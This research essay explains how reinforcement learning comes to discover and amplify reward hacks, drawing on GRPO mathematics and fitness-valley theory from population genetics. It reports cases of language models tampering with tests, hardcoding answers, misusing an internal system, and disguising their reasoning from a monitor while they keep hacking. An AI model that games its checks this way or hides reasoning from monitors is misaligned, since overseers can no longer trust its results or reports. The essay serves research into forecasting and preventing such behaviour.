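# Predicting when reinforcement learning will discover specification exploits

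## Reward exploits and the stages of their discovery

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want in a form a machine can compute, so they reward something easier to measure that usually accompanies it, such as points in a game or the number of tests a program passes. When a high score doesn't require doing the intended task, the system can learn to earn the reward without doing it. Such a behaviour is called a specification exploit, or exploit for short, and a system that uses one is reward hacking. Some exploits never appear in training, while others become dominant within a dozen steps. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can predict the outcome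 before training starts.

The best-known example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the player is supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the race, and trained a system to maximise it. The boat ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Someone who had noticed the flaw in the placing of the targets beforehand would still not have known whether the boat would ever get into the lagoon, or how long it would need to learn the timing.

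Reward exploits have become a more pressing problem now that language models write and run code. Rogero (2026) surveyed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The survey found that exploits have grown more elaborate as models have grown more capable, though results are mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. In one case, OpenAI's models misused an internal software-management system for over two months before a crash exposed them. OpenAI patched the flaw and continued training, but within days the models found another way to misuse the system. A warning before training would be useful because penalising exploits during training can also fail. If the reward includes a monitor of the model's written reasoning, the model can learn to disguise that reasoning and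 keep hacking.

### How training reinforces a behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the actions are the possible next words or word fragments. Actions are sampled from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different attempts. One complete attempt, from prompt to score, is called a rollout.

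Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, builds the whole family of policy-gradient algorithms on an update of this shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, and Δθ is the change one update makes to them. π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than a comparison average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. Lambert explains that subtracting the average makes individual updates far less noisy without changing the expected update.

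The formula has no term for behaviours that the policy did not sample. An exploit that would earn the maximum reward therefore has no direct effect on training until some rollout contains it. Training can still make the exploit more likely indirectly, because behaviours share parameters and reinforcing one may raise the probability of a related one.

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the comparison average. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of rollouts, 64 in the original work, and GRPO uses the group's average reward as the comparison. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every word in the rollout receives that advantage.

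Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at a programming problem, seven fail honestly and one passes the tests by an exploit. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the average reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.33. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure's is −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. The same exploit would have a very different advantage in a group of eight with a different mix of passes and failures.

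| The eight rollouts | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | 0 | 0 | none sampled | 0 |
| 1 exploit, 7 failures | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 exploit, 3 honest solutions, 4 failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 exploit, 7 honest solutions | 1 | 0 | 0 | none sampled |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards are equal, so all eight advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a modification of GRPO, treats this as a weakness of the method on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. It also means that an exploit's reward alone doesn't determine how strongly training reinforces it. The exploit earns 1 in each of the lower three rows, but training reinforces it most where the policy can't otherwise do the task and not at all where the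 policy always succeeds without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between the two groups. Without the division, the exploit's lead over the average would be 0.875 among failures and 0.5 in the mixed group, compared with 2.65 and 1 with it. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Dropping it would weaken the signal from hard problems that only one rollout solves, and those problems may be the most valuable. The calculation treats a rare solution and a rare exploit the same way, so any setting that helps a policy learn from a lucky success also helps it learn from a lucky exploit. GRPO also limits how far one batch can shift a probability, and the standard version penalises drift from the original model, though Lambert notes that many recent training set-ups switch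 that penalty off.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit presupposes a gap between the reward given and the task intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the gap precise by comparing two reward functions, the true one that captures what the designer wants and the proxy that the learner receives. Write J<sub>1</sub>(π) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

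$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because a choice of rooms with a higher proxy reward is then never worse for the owner.

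That safety mostly disappears when the learner may choose among all policies that act with some randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards is then hackable unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This holds even among policies that already do well on the proxy. Language models are random policies of this kind, so on this definition practically every imperfect reward for them is hackable. The result is therefore of little use for telling a dangerous training environment from a harmless one.

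The definition also counts some harmless gaps. A dishwashing robot could in principle do far more good by solving climate change, which its proxy would not reward, but it will not come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues therefore call their definition "arguably too strict" and concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest weighting each gap by the probability that the learner will encounter it during training, which is the probability a forecaster needs to estimate.

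Experimenters need a definition of an exploit that lets them count cases. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) builds an environment around an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model may edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which the model never receives, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trains models on programming problems with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for code that passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the model can satisfy by cheating. The exploit therefore earns the same reward as a real solution. *SimHack* counts hacks more broadly, including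 failed attempts at the exploit and correct programs that come with a rigged test, so the "hacking rates" in different papers do not always measure the same thing.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a kind of behavior, whereas reward-seeking, which writers often confuse with it, is a way of choosing behavior, in which a policy reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusion. Meinke (2026) separates the two with four cases in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a note posted in December. The CoastRunners boat hacks without seeking reward, because it has no concept of reward. A language model seeks reward without hacking if it notices that it could write the expected test results straight into its program but refrains because it reasons that a grader would probably catch this. A model that notices the same opportunity, concludes that doing so would earn more reward,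 and takes it does both. A model that solves the problem without thinking about the score does neither.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. For example, a model can hack without seeking reward if it has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" and never reasons about scoring. However, they expect the two to occur together in models whose exploits are sophisticated and varied.

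Counting exploits in sampled rollouts gives zero both for a reward-seeking model that refrains from cheating because it expects to be caught and for a model that never considered cheating. The difference matters for forecasting because the reward-seeking model's restraint depends on what it believes about the grader. Meinke worries that such models will misbehave as soon as they predict that graders are absent or easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by fine-tuning copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about what graders reward. Copies from later in the model's reinforcement learning followed the supposed grader's preferences more than earlier copies did, even against the wishes of users or developers. A reward-seeking policy may therefore begin to hack because its beliefs changed, even if no exploit has earned a reward before.

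### Four questions about a training run

"Will this run end in reward hacking?" bundles together four questions that call for different evidence.

1. Existence: does the environment contain an exploit?
2. Discovery: will the policy ever sample it, so that it earns a reward?
3. Amplification: will training then make it more common?
4. Dominance: when will it make up most of what the policy does?

Existence is the easiest stage to investigate, because one can ask a capable model to cheat and see whether it succeeds. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models tried to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks, without seeing the code that checks the answers. They found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%), and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. These counts are minimums,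 because a failed search does not prove that a task has no exploits. Many tasks had several different exploits, so repairing one could leave others open.

A model may hardly ever produce an exploit unprompted, even if it can find that exploit when asked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems containing 26 types of exploit, all known to the experimenters. Models of the Qwen family learned to use these exploits only very slowly in reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Whether a run discovers an exploit depends on the number of rollouts and on the starting probability, p<sub>0</sub>, which is the chance that a rollout from the untrained starting policy contains the exploit. The runs of Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 rollouts each. If p<sub>0</sub> is one in a thousand and the probability stays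 constant, a run of that length will contain the exploit about 59 times. If p<sub>0</sub> is one in ten million, only about one run in 170 will contain it at all. These figures are only a first approximation, because training changes the probability.

Discovery and amplification are hard to tell apart from training results alone. Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models the same opportunity to tamper with the puzzle or its tests, and only two learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The other six may never have sampled the exploit, or may have sampled it too rarely for training to reinforce it. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of these models still started with hacking rates near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peaks of 80 to 90%,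 while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

Amplification also depends on what else there is to learn. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company's blog post, describes training a small Llama model to write short texts under rules of style, with an undisclosed bonus for the word "silver". When a text scored only if it satisfied every rule at once, which the model almost never managed, "silver" reached half of the responses by step 38. When the score was an average over seven rules, which left room for gradual improvement, this took until step 77. On a task so easy that the model had mastered it from the start, it took 47 steps. The exploit could still spread there because the bonus was added to the task reward, so a text with "silver" scored higher than an equally good text without it. In the table above, the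 exploit earns the same reward as an honest solution, so it gets no push when the policy always solves the task (bottom row). A forecast of amplification therefore depends on whether the exploit adds to the reward for an honest solution or only matches it.

Deng and colleagues date an exploit's dominance by its onset, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain it. They found that a policy with a higher hacking rate before training could reach onset much later than one with a lower rate. Onset also varied when the same starting policy was trained with different recipes (the choice and order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate), and even between repeated runs of one recipe. In one of their environments, the most common way to pass the weak check at the start was an ordinary wrong program that happened to get the visible examples right. Programs with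 the expected answers written into them came to dominate, although they were considerably rarer at the start.

A forecast can therefore answer one of the four questions correctly and fail on another. An audit may correctly identify an exploit that no run ever samples. A forecaster may correctly infer from a low starting rate that discovery will be slow, but be wrong about which of two policies the exploit will take over first. Deng and colleagues predicted the typical onset of exploitation for unseen recipes with an error of about 11%, but their method learns from earlier runs in the same environment and needs a detector for an already identified exploit. It cannot determine whether the environment contains another exploit that nobody has thought to look for.

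## Fitness landscapes and how populations cross valleys

A search by trial and error can miss a better solution that is only two or three changes away if the changes help only in combination. Biologists encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. An organism may gain nothing from a new signalling molecule or a new receptor for it until it has both. Population geneticists have worked out how long a population takes to acquire such a combination, and which quantities determine that time.

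### Wright's picture

The idea of a fitness landscape goes back to a 1932 paper by the geneticist Sewall Wright. As Pigliucci (2008) recounts in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright calculated that even if higher organisms had only about 1,000 genes, a low estimate at the time, the possible gene combinations would far outnumber the particles in the universe, so a species can occupy only a tiny fraction of them. He pictured the combinations arranged so that neighbours differ by a single gene, with height representing how well adapted each combination is. Natural selection moves a population up the nearest peak and keeps it there, even if there are higher peaks across valleys of less fit combinations. For Wright, the problem of evolution was how a species could "find its way from lower to higher peaks".

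Pigliucci thinks Wright's drawing of a fitness landscape is deeply flawed. Wright estimated that an accurate version would need about 9,000 dimensions, but he drew it in two. A flat drawing can't place every combination of genes beside all its neighbours, so its contour lines don't measure anything. It may also make peaks look more isolated than they are. Later theorists argued that with thousands of directions to move in, a population may find a way round a valley that looks impassable in two dimensions.

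### Peaks, valleys and neutral networks

A formal definition avoids the problem with the drawing. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (Verel, Collard and Clergue, 2007) defines a fitness landscape as a set of possible solutions, a rule that lists each solution's neighbours, and a function that scores each solution. In biology, the solutions are genotypes (an organism's genetic make-up), the neighbours of a genotype are usually those one mutation away, and the score is fitness, or how fast the organism reproduces relative to others.

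A local optimum is a solution with no higher-scoring neighbour, so whether a solution is one depends on how neighbours are defined as well as on the score. Suppose a genotype has fitness 1, either of two mutations alone lowers it to 0.99, and both together raise it to 1.1. The original genotype is a local optimum if neighbours differ by one mutation, but not if they may differ by two.

*Game changing mutation* defines a fitness valley as lying between two local optima that are at least two mutations apart. The second optimum is higher than the first, and no other local optimum lies on a shortest route between them. The valley's length is the number of mutations between the two optima, and its depth is the drop in fitness from the first optimum to the lowest point on the way.

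Neighbouring solutions can also be equally fit. Verel and colleagues call a set of equally fit solutions a neutral network if any member can be reached from any other by moving between neighbours without changing the score. Selection doesn't affect movement within the network, so a population drifts across it at random. Because the members have different neighbours, drift may bring the population within one mutation of an improvement. According to Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, nearly all mutations are either effectively neutral or lethal, which would make plateaus the main feature of real landscapes. Ruggedness, or how jagged a landscape is overall, is a separate property with its own statistics.

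### Two routes across a valley

The simplest valley has one intermediate genotype. An asexual population of N individuals starts with the original genotype, which has fitness 1. A first mutation, with probability u<sub>0</sub> per individual per generation, produces a single mutant with fitness 1 − δ, where δ is the intermediate's fitness disadvantage. A second mutation, with probability u<sub>1</sub>, turns a single mutant into a double mutant with fitness 1 + s, where s is the double mutant's advantage over the original genotype.

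In sequential fixation, the whole population first moves to the worse type. A single mutant appears, and its descendants happen to multiply until they have replaced everyone else, which geneticists call fixation. The second mutation then arises in a population made up of single mutants. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, give the probability that the descendants of one single mutant take over:

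$$\rho = \frac{e^{\delta}-1}{e^{N\delta}-1}$$

In a population of size N, the chance that a single mutant with fitness disadvantage δ takes over is close to 1/N if Nδ is well below 1, the same as for a mutation that doesn't affect fitness. If Nδ is large, the chance is about δe<sup>−Nδ</sup>. A larger population makes a takeover exponentially less likely because the worse type must spread by chance for longer while selection works against it.

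In stochastic tunnelling, the intermediate never becomes common. A few single mutants are alive at any time, but their lines soon die out and new ones replace them. Occasionally one of these lines produces a double mutant before it disappears. The double mutant is fitter than the rest of the population, so its descendants can spread, and the population moves from one peak to the other even though most of its members were never in the valley. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak worked out the rate of tunnelling for large populations in 2004. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* uses "stochastic tunneling" more narrowly, for both mutations arising in the same generation, which is much rarer.

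### How fast tunnelling works

The rate of tunnelling depends on how often single mutants arise and how often one of them succeeds. They arise Nu<sub>0</sub> times per generation. Let q be the probability that a given single mutant's line produces a double mutant whose own descendants escape early extinction. For small mutation rates and costs, the result of Iwasa, Michor and Nowak reduces to the form that Weissman and colleagues derive:

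$$q \approx \frac{-\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4u_1 s}}{2}$$

This simplifies in two cases:

$$q \approx \sqrt{u_1 s}\;\;\text{if } \delta \ll 2\sqrt{u_1 s}, \qquad q \approx \frac{u_1 s}{\delta}\;\;\text{if } \delta \gg 2\sqrt{u_1 s}.$$

Weissman and colleagues explain both by counting how many chances a line gets to mutate again. Most lines die out within a few generations, but a neutral line survives for T generations with a probability of about 1/T. A line that survives this long grows to about T individuals, so it gets roughly T² chances. Each chance succeeds with probability u<sub>1</sub>s, because the second mutation occurs with probability u<sub>1</sub> and the new double mutant escapes extinction with a probability of about s. A line is therefore likely to succeed once T reaches 1/√(u<sub>1</sub>s), and it survives that long with probability √(u<sub>1</sub>s).

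If the intermediate lowers fitness by δ, selection limits this growth, and the line almost never exceeds about 1/δ individuals. It reaches that size with a probability of about δ and then has about 1/δ² chances to succeed, so the overall success probability is about δ × u<sub>1</sub>s/δ², or u<sub>1</sub>s/δ. If δ is very small, the line usually succeeds or dies out before selection has much effect, so the intermediate is effectively neutral.

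| Route | When it applies | Expected generations until the double mutant establishes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fixation | ρ exceeds q (small populations) | 1/(Nu<sub>0</sub>ρ) + 1/(Nu<sub>1</sub>(s + δ)) |
| Tunnelling, costly intermediate | q exceeds ρ, and δ ≫ 2√(u<sub>1</sub>s) | δ/(Nu<sub>0</sub>u<sub>1</sub>s) |
| Tunnelling, nearly neutral intermediate, Nu<sub>0</sub> ≪ 1 | N ≫ 1/√(u<sub>1</sub>s), and δ ≪ 2√(u<sub>1</sub>s) | 1/(Nu<sub>0</sub>√(u<sub>1</sub>s)) |
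| Tunnelling, nearly neutral intermediate, Nu<sub>0</sub> ≫ 1 | δ ≪ √(πNu<sub>0</sub>u<sub>1</sub>s/2) | √(π/(2Nu<sub>0</sub>u<sub>1</sub>s)) |

The last row differs because new single mutants arise so often that many lines coexist, and a later line can overtake the first one destined to succeed. All four formulas assume that the benefit s is well above 1/N and well below 1. They also fail in populations so large that double mutants arise every generation, where chance hardly matters. Weissman and colleagues checked the theory against 500 simulated populations for each set of parameters. The predictions matched the simulations very closely overall, but those for neutral intermediates were off by about 30% where Nu<sub>0</sub> is close to 1.

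### A worked example

Take a population of 100,000, mutation rates of 0.00001 for both steps, and an intermediate with a cost of 1%. One new single mutant arises per generation on average, and its line adds up to about 100 individual lifetimes (1/δ) before it dies out. About 100 single mutants are therefore alive at any time, a thousandth of the population. Each has a chance of 1 in 100,000 of producing a double mutant, so one appears about every 1,000 generations:

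$$\frac{N u_0 u_1}{\delta} = \frac{100{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times 0.00001}{0.01} = 0.001 \text{ per generation.}$$

Most new double mutants die out by chance despite their advantage. If the benefit is 10%, about one in ten survives, and the expected wait for one that survives is about 10,000 generations. If both mutations had to occur in the same generation, the wait would be 100 times as long.

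Sequential fixation is effectively impossible here. Nδ is 1,000, so each single mutant takes over with a probability of about 0.01 × e<sup>−1000</sup>, or 10<sup>−436</sup>. The two routes are equally likely at a population of about 460. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* gives a similar threshold with 2δ in place of δ. The exact crossover therefore depends on the model of reproduction, but a population of 100,000 is far above it in both cases.

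Keeping the other numbers fixed and varying the population size gives these approximate waits:

| Population | 1% cost: dominant route | 1% cost: generations | No cost: generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | sequential fixation | 180,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | tunnelling | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | tunnelling | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | tunnelling | 10,000 | 1,300 |

When the intermediate type is less fit than the original, the population of 1,000 takes longest to cross the valley. It is too large for the intermediate to take over by chance, and too small to produce many short-lived lineages of it. Increasing the population size can therefore slow a crossing before speeding it up. When the intermediate is no less fit, crossing never takes longer in a larger population.

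The slow middle range is relevant to Wright's own solution. He proposed that a species divides into small local groups, that random change carries some of them off their peak, and that a group which reaches a higher peak then spreads. Pigliucci notes that biologists still dispute how often this happens. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) models a population split into equal groups connected by migration, and finds that splitting speeds up a crossing significantly only if each group on its own would cross by sequential fixation. By the numbers above, ten isolated groups of 100 would produce their first successful double mutant after about 25,000 generations, compared with a million for one undivided population of 1,000. Splitting a population of 100,000 into ten groups of 10,000 would gain almost nothing, because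 the rate of tunnelling is already proportional to the total number of individuals.

### Longer valleys and multiple paths

A valley that takes three mutations to cross has two intermediates in a row. For large populations, Weissman and colleagues find the success probability by applying the same argument repeatedly, with the prospects of a double mutant taking the place of the benefit s. If K mutations are needed and every intermediate is costly, then

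$$q \approx s \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{u_j}{\delta_j}.$$

In the example, u/δ is 0.001, so each additional step that lowers fitness makes success 1,000 times less likely. A neutral step reduces the chance far less. If both intermediates are neutral, q falls only from 0.001 to 0.0001 when the valley grows from two mutations to three, because a line that happens to grow large has many chances at both remaining mutations. This requires a population well above 10,000, since the neutral type may otherwise take over first. A long series of neutral steps can therefore be easier to cross than a shorter series that lowers fitness.

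Real landscapes also offer more than one way across a valley. If any of M different second mutations can complete the crossing, tunnelling is M times as fast when the single mutant is deleterious, but only √M times as fast when it is neutral. With M options, a neutral lineage needs only 1/M as many chances to mutate, so it can succeed at a smaller size. But its probability of growing large enough to get a given number of chances is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so success becomes only √M times as likely.

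*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2009) examines how much fitness loss a population can offset by being able to acquire mutations in any order. It compares a ridge, where d mutations must occur in a fixed order and the intermediates lose no fitness, with a broad valley, where the mutations can occur in any of d! orders but the intermediates are less fit. Mutations are assumed to be so rare that each one takes over or vanishes before the next arises, which rules out tunnelling. Large populations cross the broad valley as fast as the ridge when the population size times the fitness loss equals a constant that depends on d. For five mutations the constant is about 4, so in a population of 1,000 the 120 possible orders make up for a fitness loss of only about 0.4%.

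A population may cross a valley even when it could improve directly. With the figures used above, a mutation that immediately gives a 10% benefit succeeds with probability 0.1, and a neutral first step towards a pair of mutations that together give the same benefit succeeds with probability 0.001. If there are more than 100 times as many such first steps as direct improvements, and they lead to separate pairs, the population will probably find a pair first. Weissman and colleagues consider this plausible near a peak, where few direct improvements remain, and cite a study of the influenza virus in which it seems to have happened.

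### Length and depth in search algorithms

Computer scientists face the same obstacle when they search for high-scoring strings of bits. Elitist algorithms never give up the best solution found so far, while others sometimes accept a worse one. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) proved how long each kind takes to cross the same valley. The valley is a path of strings, each differing from the next by one bit. The score falls by d<sub>1</sub> over ℓ<sub>1</sub> steps and then rises by a larger amount d<sub>2</sub> over ℓ<sub>2</sub> steps. Strings off the path score so badly that the search stays on it.

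Their elitist algorithm holds one string of n bits. In each round it flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the result if the score is at least as high. It can't stop inside the valley, so it must jump from the first peak to a point on the far slope that is at least as high. That takes ℓ* = ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ⌈d<sub>1</sub>ℓ<sub>2</sub>/d<sub>2</sub>⌉ particular bit flips in one round, which have a probability of about n<sup>−ℓ*</sup>. The expected time is proportional to n<sup>ℓ*</sup>, so each extra flip required multiplies it by n. Making the whole valley twice as deep doesn't change the expected time, because the algorithm never visits the bottom.

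The Metropolis algorithm flips one bit at a time. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss of size Δ with probability e<sup>−αΔ</sup>, so a larger α makes losses less likely to be accepted. Oliveto and colleagues treat the descent as a gambling match between a player with one dollar and an opponent with ℓ<sub>1</sub> − 1 dollars. The player must win all the opponent's money for the algorithm to reach the bottom before returning to the peak. The algorithm is equally likely to propose a step down or a step back up, but it always accepts the step back up, so the odds favour the opponent. Each level of the descent contributes a factor of about e<sup>−αd<sub>1</sub>/ℓ<sub>1</sub></sup> to the player's chance of winning. Over ℓ<sub>1</sub> levels these factors multiply to about e<sup>−αd<sub>1</sub></sup>, which depends on the total drop d<sub>1</sub> but not on the number of steps. The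 expected time is at most proportional to n·e<sup>αd<sub>1</sub>(1+1/ℓ<sub>1</sub>)</sup>, plus a term for the climb that is proportional to the far slope's length.

The contrast is stark for strings of 10,000 bits with α = 1, leaving out constant factors and the climb:

| Valley | Elitist algorithm | Metropolis (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps down by 4, 4 steps up by 8 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 million |
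| Twice as deep: down by 8, up by 16 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 220 million |
| Twice as long: 8 steps each way, original heights | 10<sup>48</sup> | 0.9 million |

The slight fall in the last cell comes from the looseness of the bound, not from a real advantage of longer valleys. Longer valleys also slow Metropolis, because the result holds only if α is large enough for the algorithm to climb reliably, which means αd<sub>1</sub> must grow at least as fast as ℓ<sub>1</sub>. With the best choice of α, the time still grows exponentially with length, but each extra step in the valley multiplies the time by a constant instead of by n.

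Accepting losses helped so much partly because, in the valley Oliveto and colleagues built, a random flip is as likely to move forward along the path as back. In many standard test problems, the score depends only on how many bits are correct. Close to the solution, most flips spoil a correct bit, so a search that has stepped into the valley has many more ways to go back than forward. On Cliff, one such problem, earlier work had found only a small gain from accepting losses. *Escaping Local Optima with Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* mentions a similar result for the benchmark Jump, where an algorithm that could discard its best solutions did no better than elitist ones.

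Oliveto and colleagues also proved their result about valley depth for an algorithm taken directly from population genetics. The algorithm holds a single solution and accepts each change with the probability that a mutation with the same effect on fitness would take over a population of a given size. It searches by sequential fixation, so it has the same weakness as sequential fixation in populations. With a population parameter of 100,000, it would practically never enter a valley if doing so lowered fitness by 1%.

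An actual population of that size escapes the problem because it does not have to move as a whole. Most individuals stay on the peak while a few are in the valley, so the tunnelling rate is divided by the valley's depth rather than falling exponentially with it. As with the elitist algorithm, the main difficulty for tunnelling is the valley's length, but each extra step lowers the chance of success by less. In the worked example, an extra deleterious intermediate makes success 1,000 times less likely, whereas one more mutation required in the same generation would make it 100,000 times less likely.

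### Which quantities matter most

For tunnelling through costly intermediates with equal mutation rates u and equal costs δ, the expected wait for a combination of K mutations is about

$$\frac{\delta^{K-1}}{N\,u^{K}\,s}.$$

Raising the population size tenfold shortens the wait tenfold, whatever the valley's length. Raising the mutation rate tenfold shortens it 100-fold if two mutations are needed and 1,000-fold if three are. Reducing the intermediates' fitness disadvantage tenfold shortens the wait tenfold for each intermediate, but only until they become effectively neutral, which happens at a disadvantage of about 0.2% in the two-mutation example. Doubling the final benefit halves the wait if the intermediates reduce fitness, but hardly changes it over a long neutral plateau.

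An experimenter can often measure or set the population size and mutation rate, which are properties of the search process. A valley's length and depth are properties of the landscape, and estimating them requires the scores of intermediates that the population has rarely or never produced. Weissman and colleagues concede that biologists know very little about which landscapes are typical in nature, so they can calculate the crossing rate for any given valley but cannot say how often evolution crosses one.

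## Why policy training gets stuck

Population genetics can be used to calculate how long it takes to cross a valley once someone has specified the landscape. It isn't obvious what the landscape is for a policy in training. For a language model, there are at least three ways to define the candidates and their neighbours. The candidates can be single behaviours, such as programs, with neighbours that differ by a word or a line. They can be probability distributions over behaviours, scored by expected reward, with neighbours that differ slightly in their probabilities. Or they can be settings of the network's weights, with neighbours one small update apart.

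A valley can separate an exploit from the honest solution in one of these landscapes and not in another. Among single programs, the honest solution and the complete exploit are two peaks with a valley between them, because a program that tampers with half of a test file usually fails. But training changes the weights rather than editing one program, so it shifts the probabilities of all programs at once.

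### Mixing two behaviours removes the valley

Suppose policy A works honestly and earns an expected reward of J<sub>A</sub>, while policy B always uses the exploit and earns a higher J<sub>B</sub>. A third policy uses B in a fraction m of its rollouts and A in the rest. Its expected reward is

$$J(m) = (1-m)J_A + mJ_B = J_A + m(J_B - J_A).$$

Expected reward rises linearly with m, even if all the behaviours halfway between A and B score zero, because the mixture never produces a halfway behaviour. Tunnelling populations benefit in the same way, since most individuals can stay on the old peak while a few are elsewhere.

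A task with many steps needs a further argument, because the policy chooses anew at each step and can't toss a coin at the start and remember the result. A language model doesn't need the coin because its input includes the text so far, so once it has written the first line of the exploit, it can continue with the exploit. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves the general result that, when the policy observes the full state, a continuous path leads from every policy to an optimal one without the reward ever falling. The proof mixes the frequencies with which the starting and optimal policies take each action in each state, then calculates the action probabilities that produce the mixture. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the same fact another way, that the policies earning at least a given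 reward form one connected region, whatever that reward is.

A learner that could represent every mixture of policies and compute the slope exactly would therefore never have to cross a valley in expected reward. Real learners can represent only some mixtures, and they estimate the slope from sampled rollouts.

### A policy with a single peak

Robot control software often draws each action, such as the force at a joint, from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Training can shift the curve's centre and change its width, but the curve always has one peak. Suppose an action can be any number. Actions within 0.25 of 0 are the intended behaviour and get a reward of 1, actions within 0.25 of 3 are an exploit and get a reward of 2, and all others get nothing. The table shows what happens as the curve's centre moves from 0 to 3 with a fixed standard deviation.

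| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the exploit from 0 | Expected reward centred on 0 | Lowest expected reward on the way | Expected reward centred on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.16 | no dip below the start | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000002 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With the widest curve, the expected reward has no valley. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) explains that this happens because the expected reward for a given centre is the reward averaged over the bell curve, and this averaging can remove dips but can't add any. With the narrowest curve, the expected reward must fall by about 95% before it rises. An equal mixture of two narrow curves, one on each peak, would earn 0.57, but no single bell curve has that shape.

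Training narrows the curve. Reducing the standard deviation of a policy centred on 0 from 1 to 0.5 nearly doubles its expected reward, but cuts its chance of hitting the exploit from about one in 400 to about one in 50 million per rollout. Runs in the experiments of Deng and colleagues averaged 59,000 rollouts. In a run of that length, the wider curve would hit the exploit about 140 times, while the narrower one would hit it in roughly one run out of 900. The outcome depends on whether the policy samples the exploit before the curve becomes too narrow.

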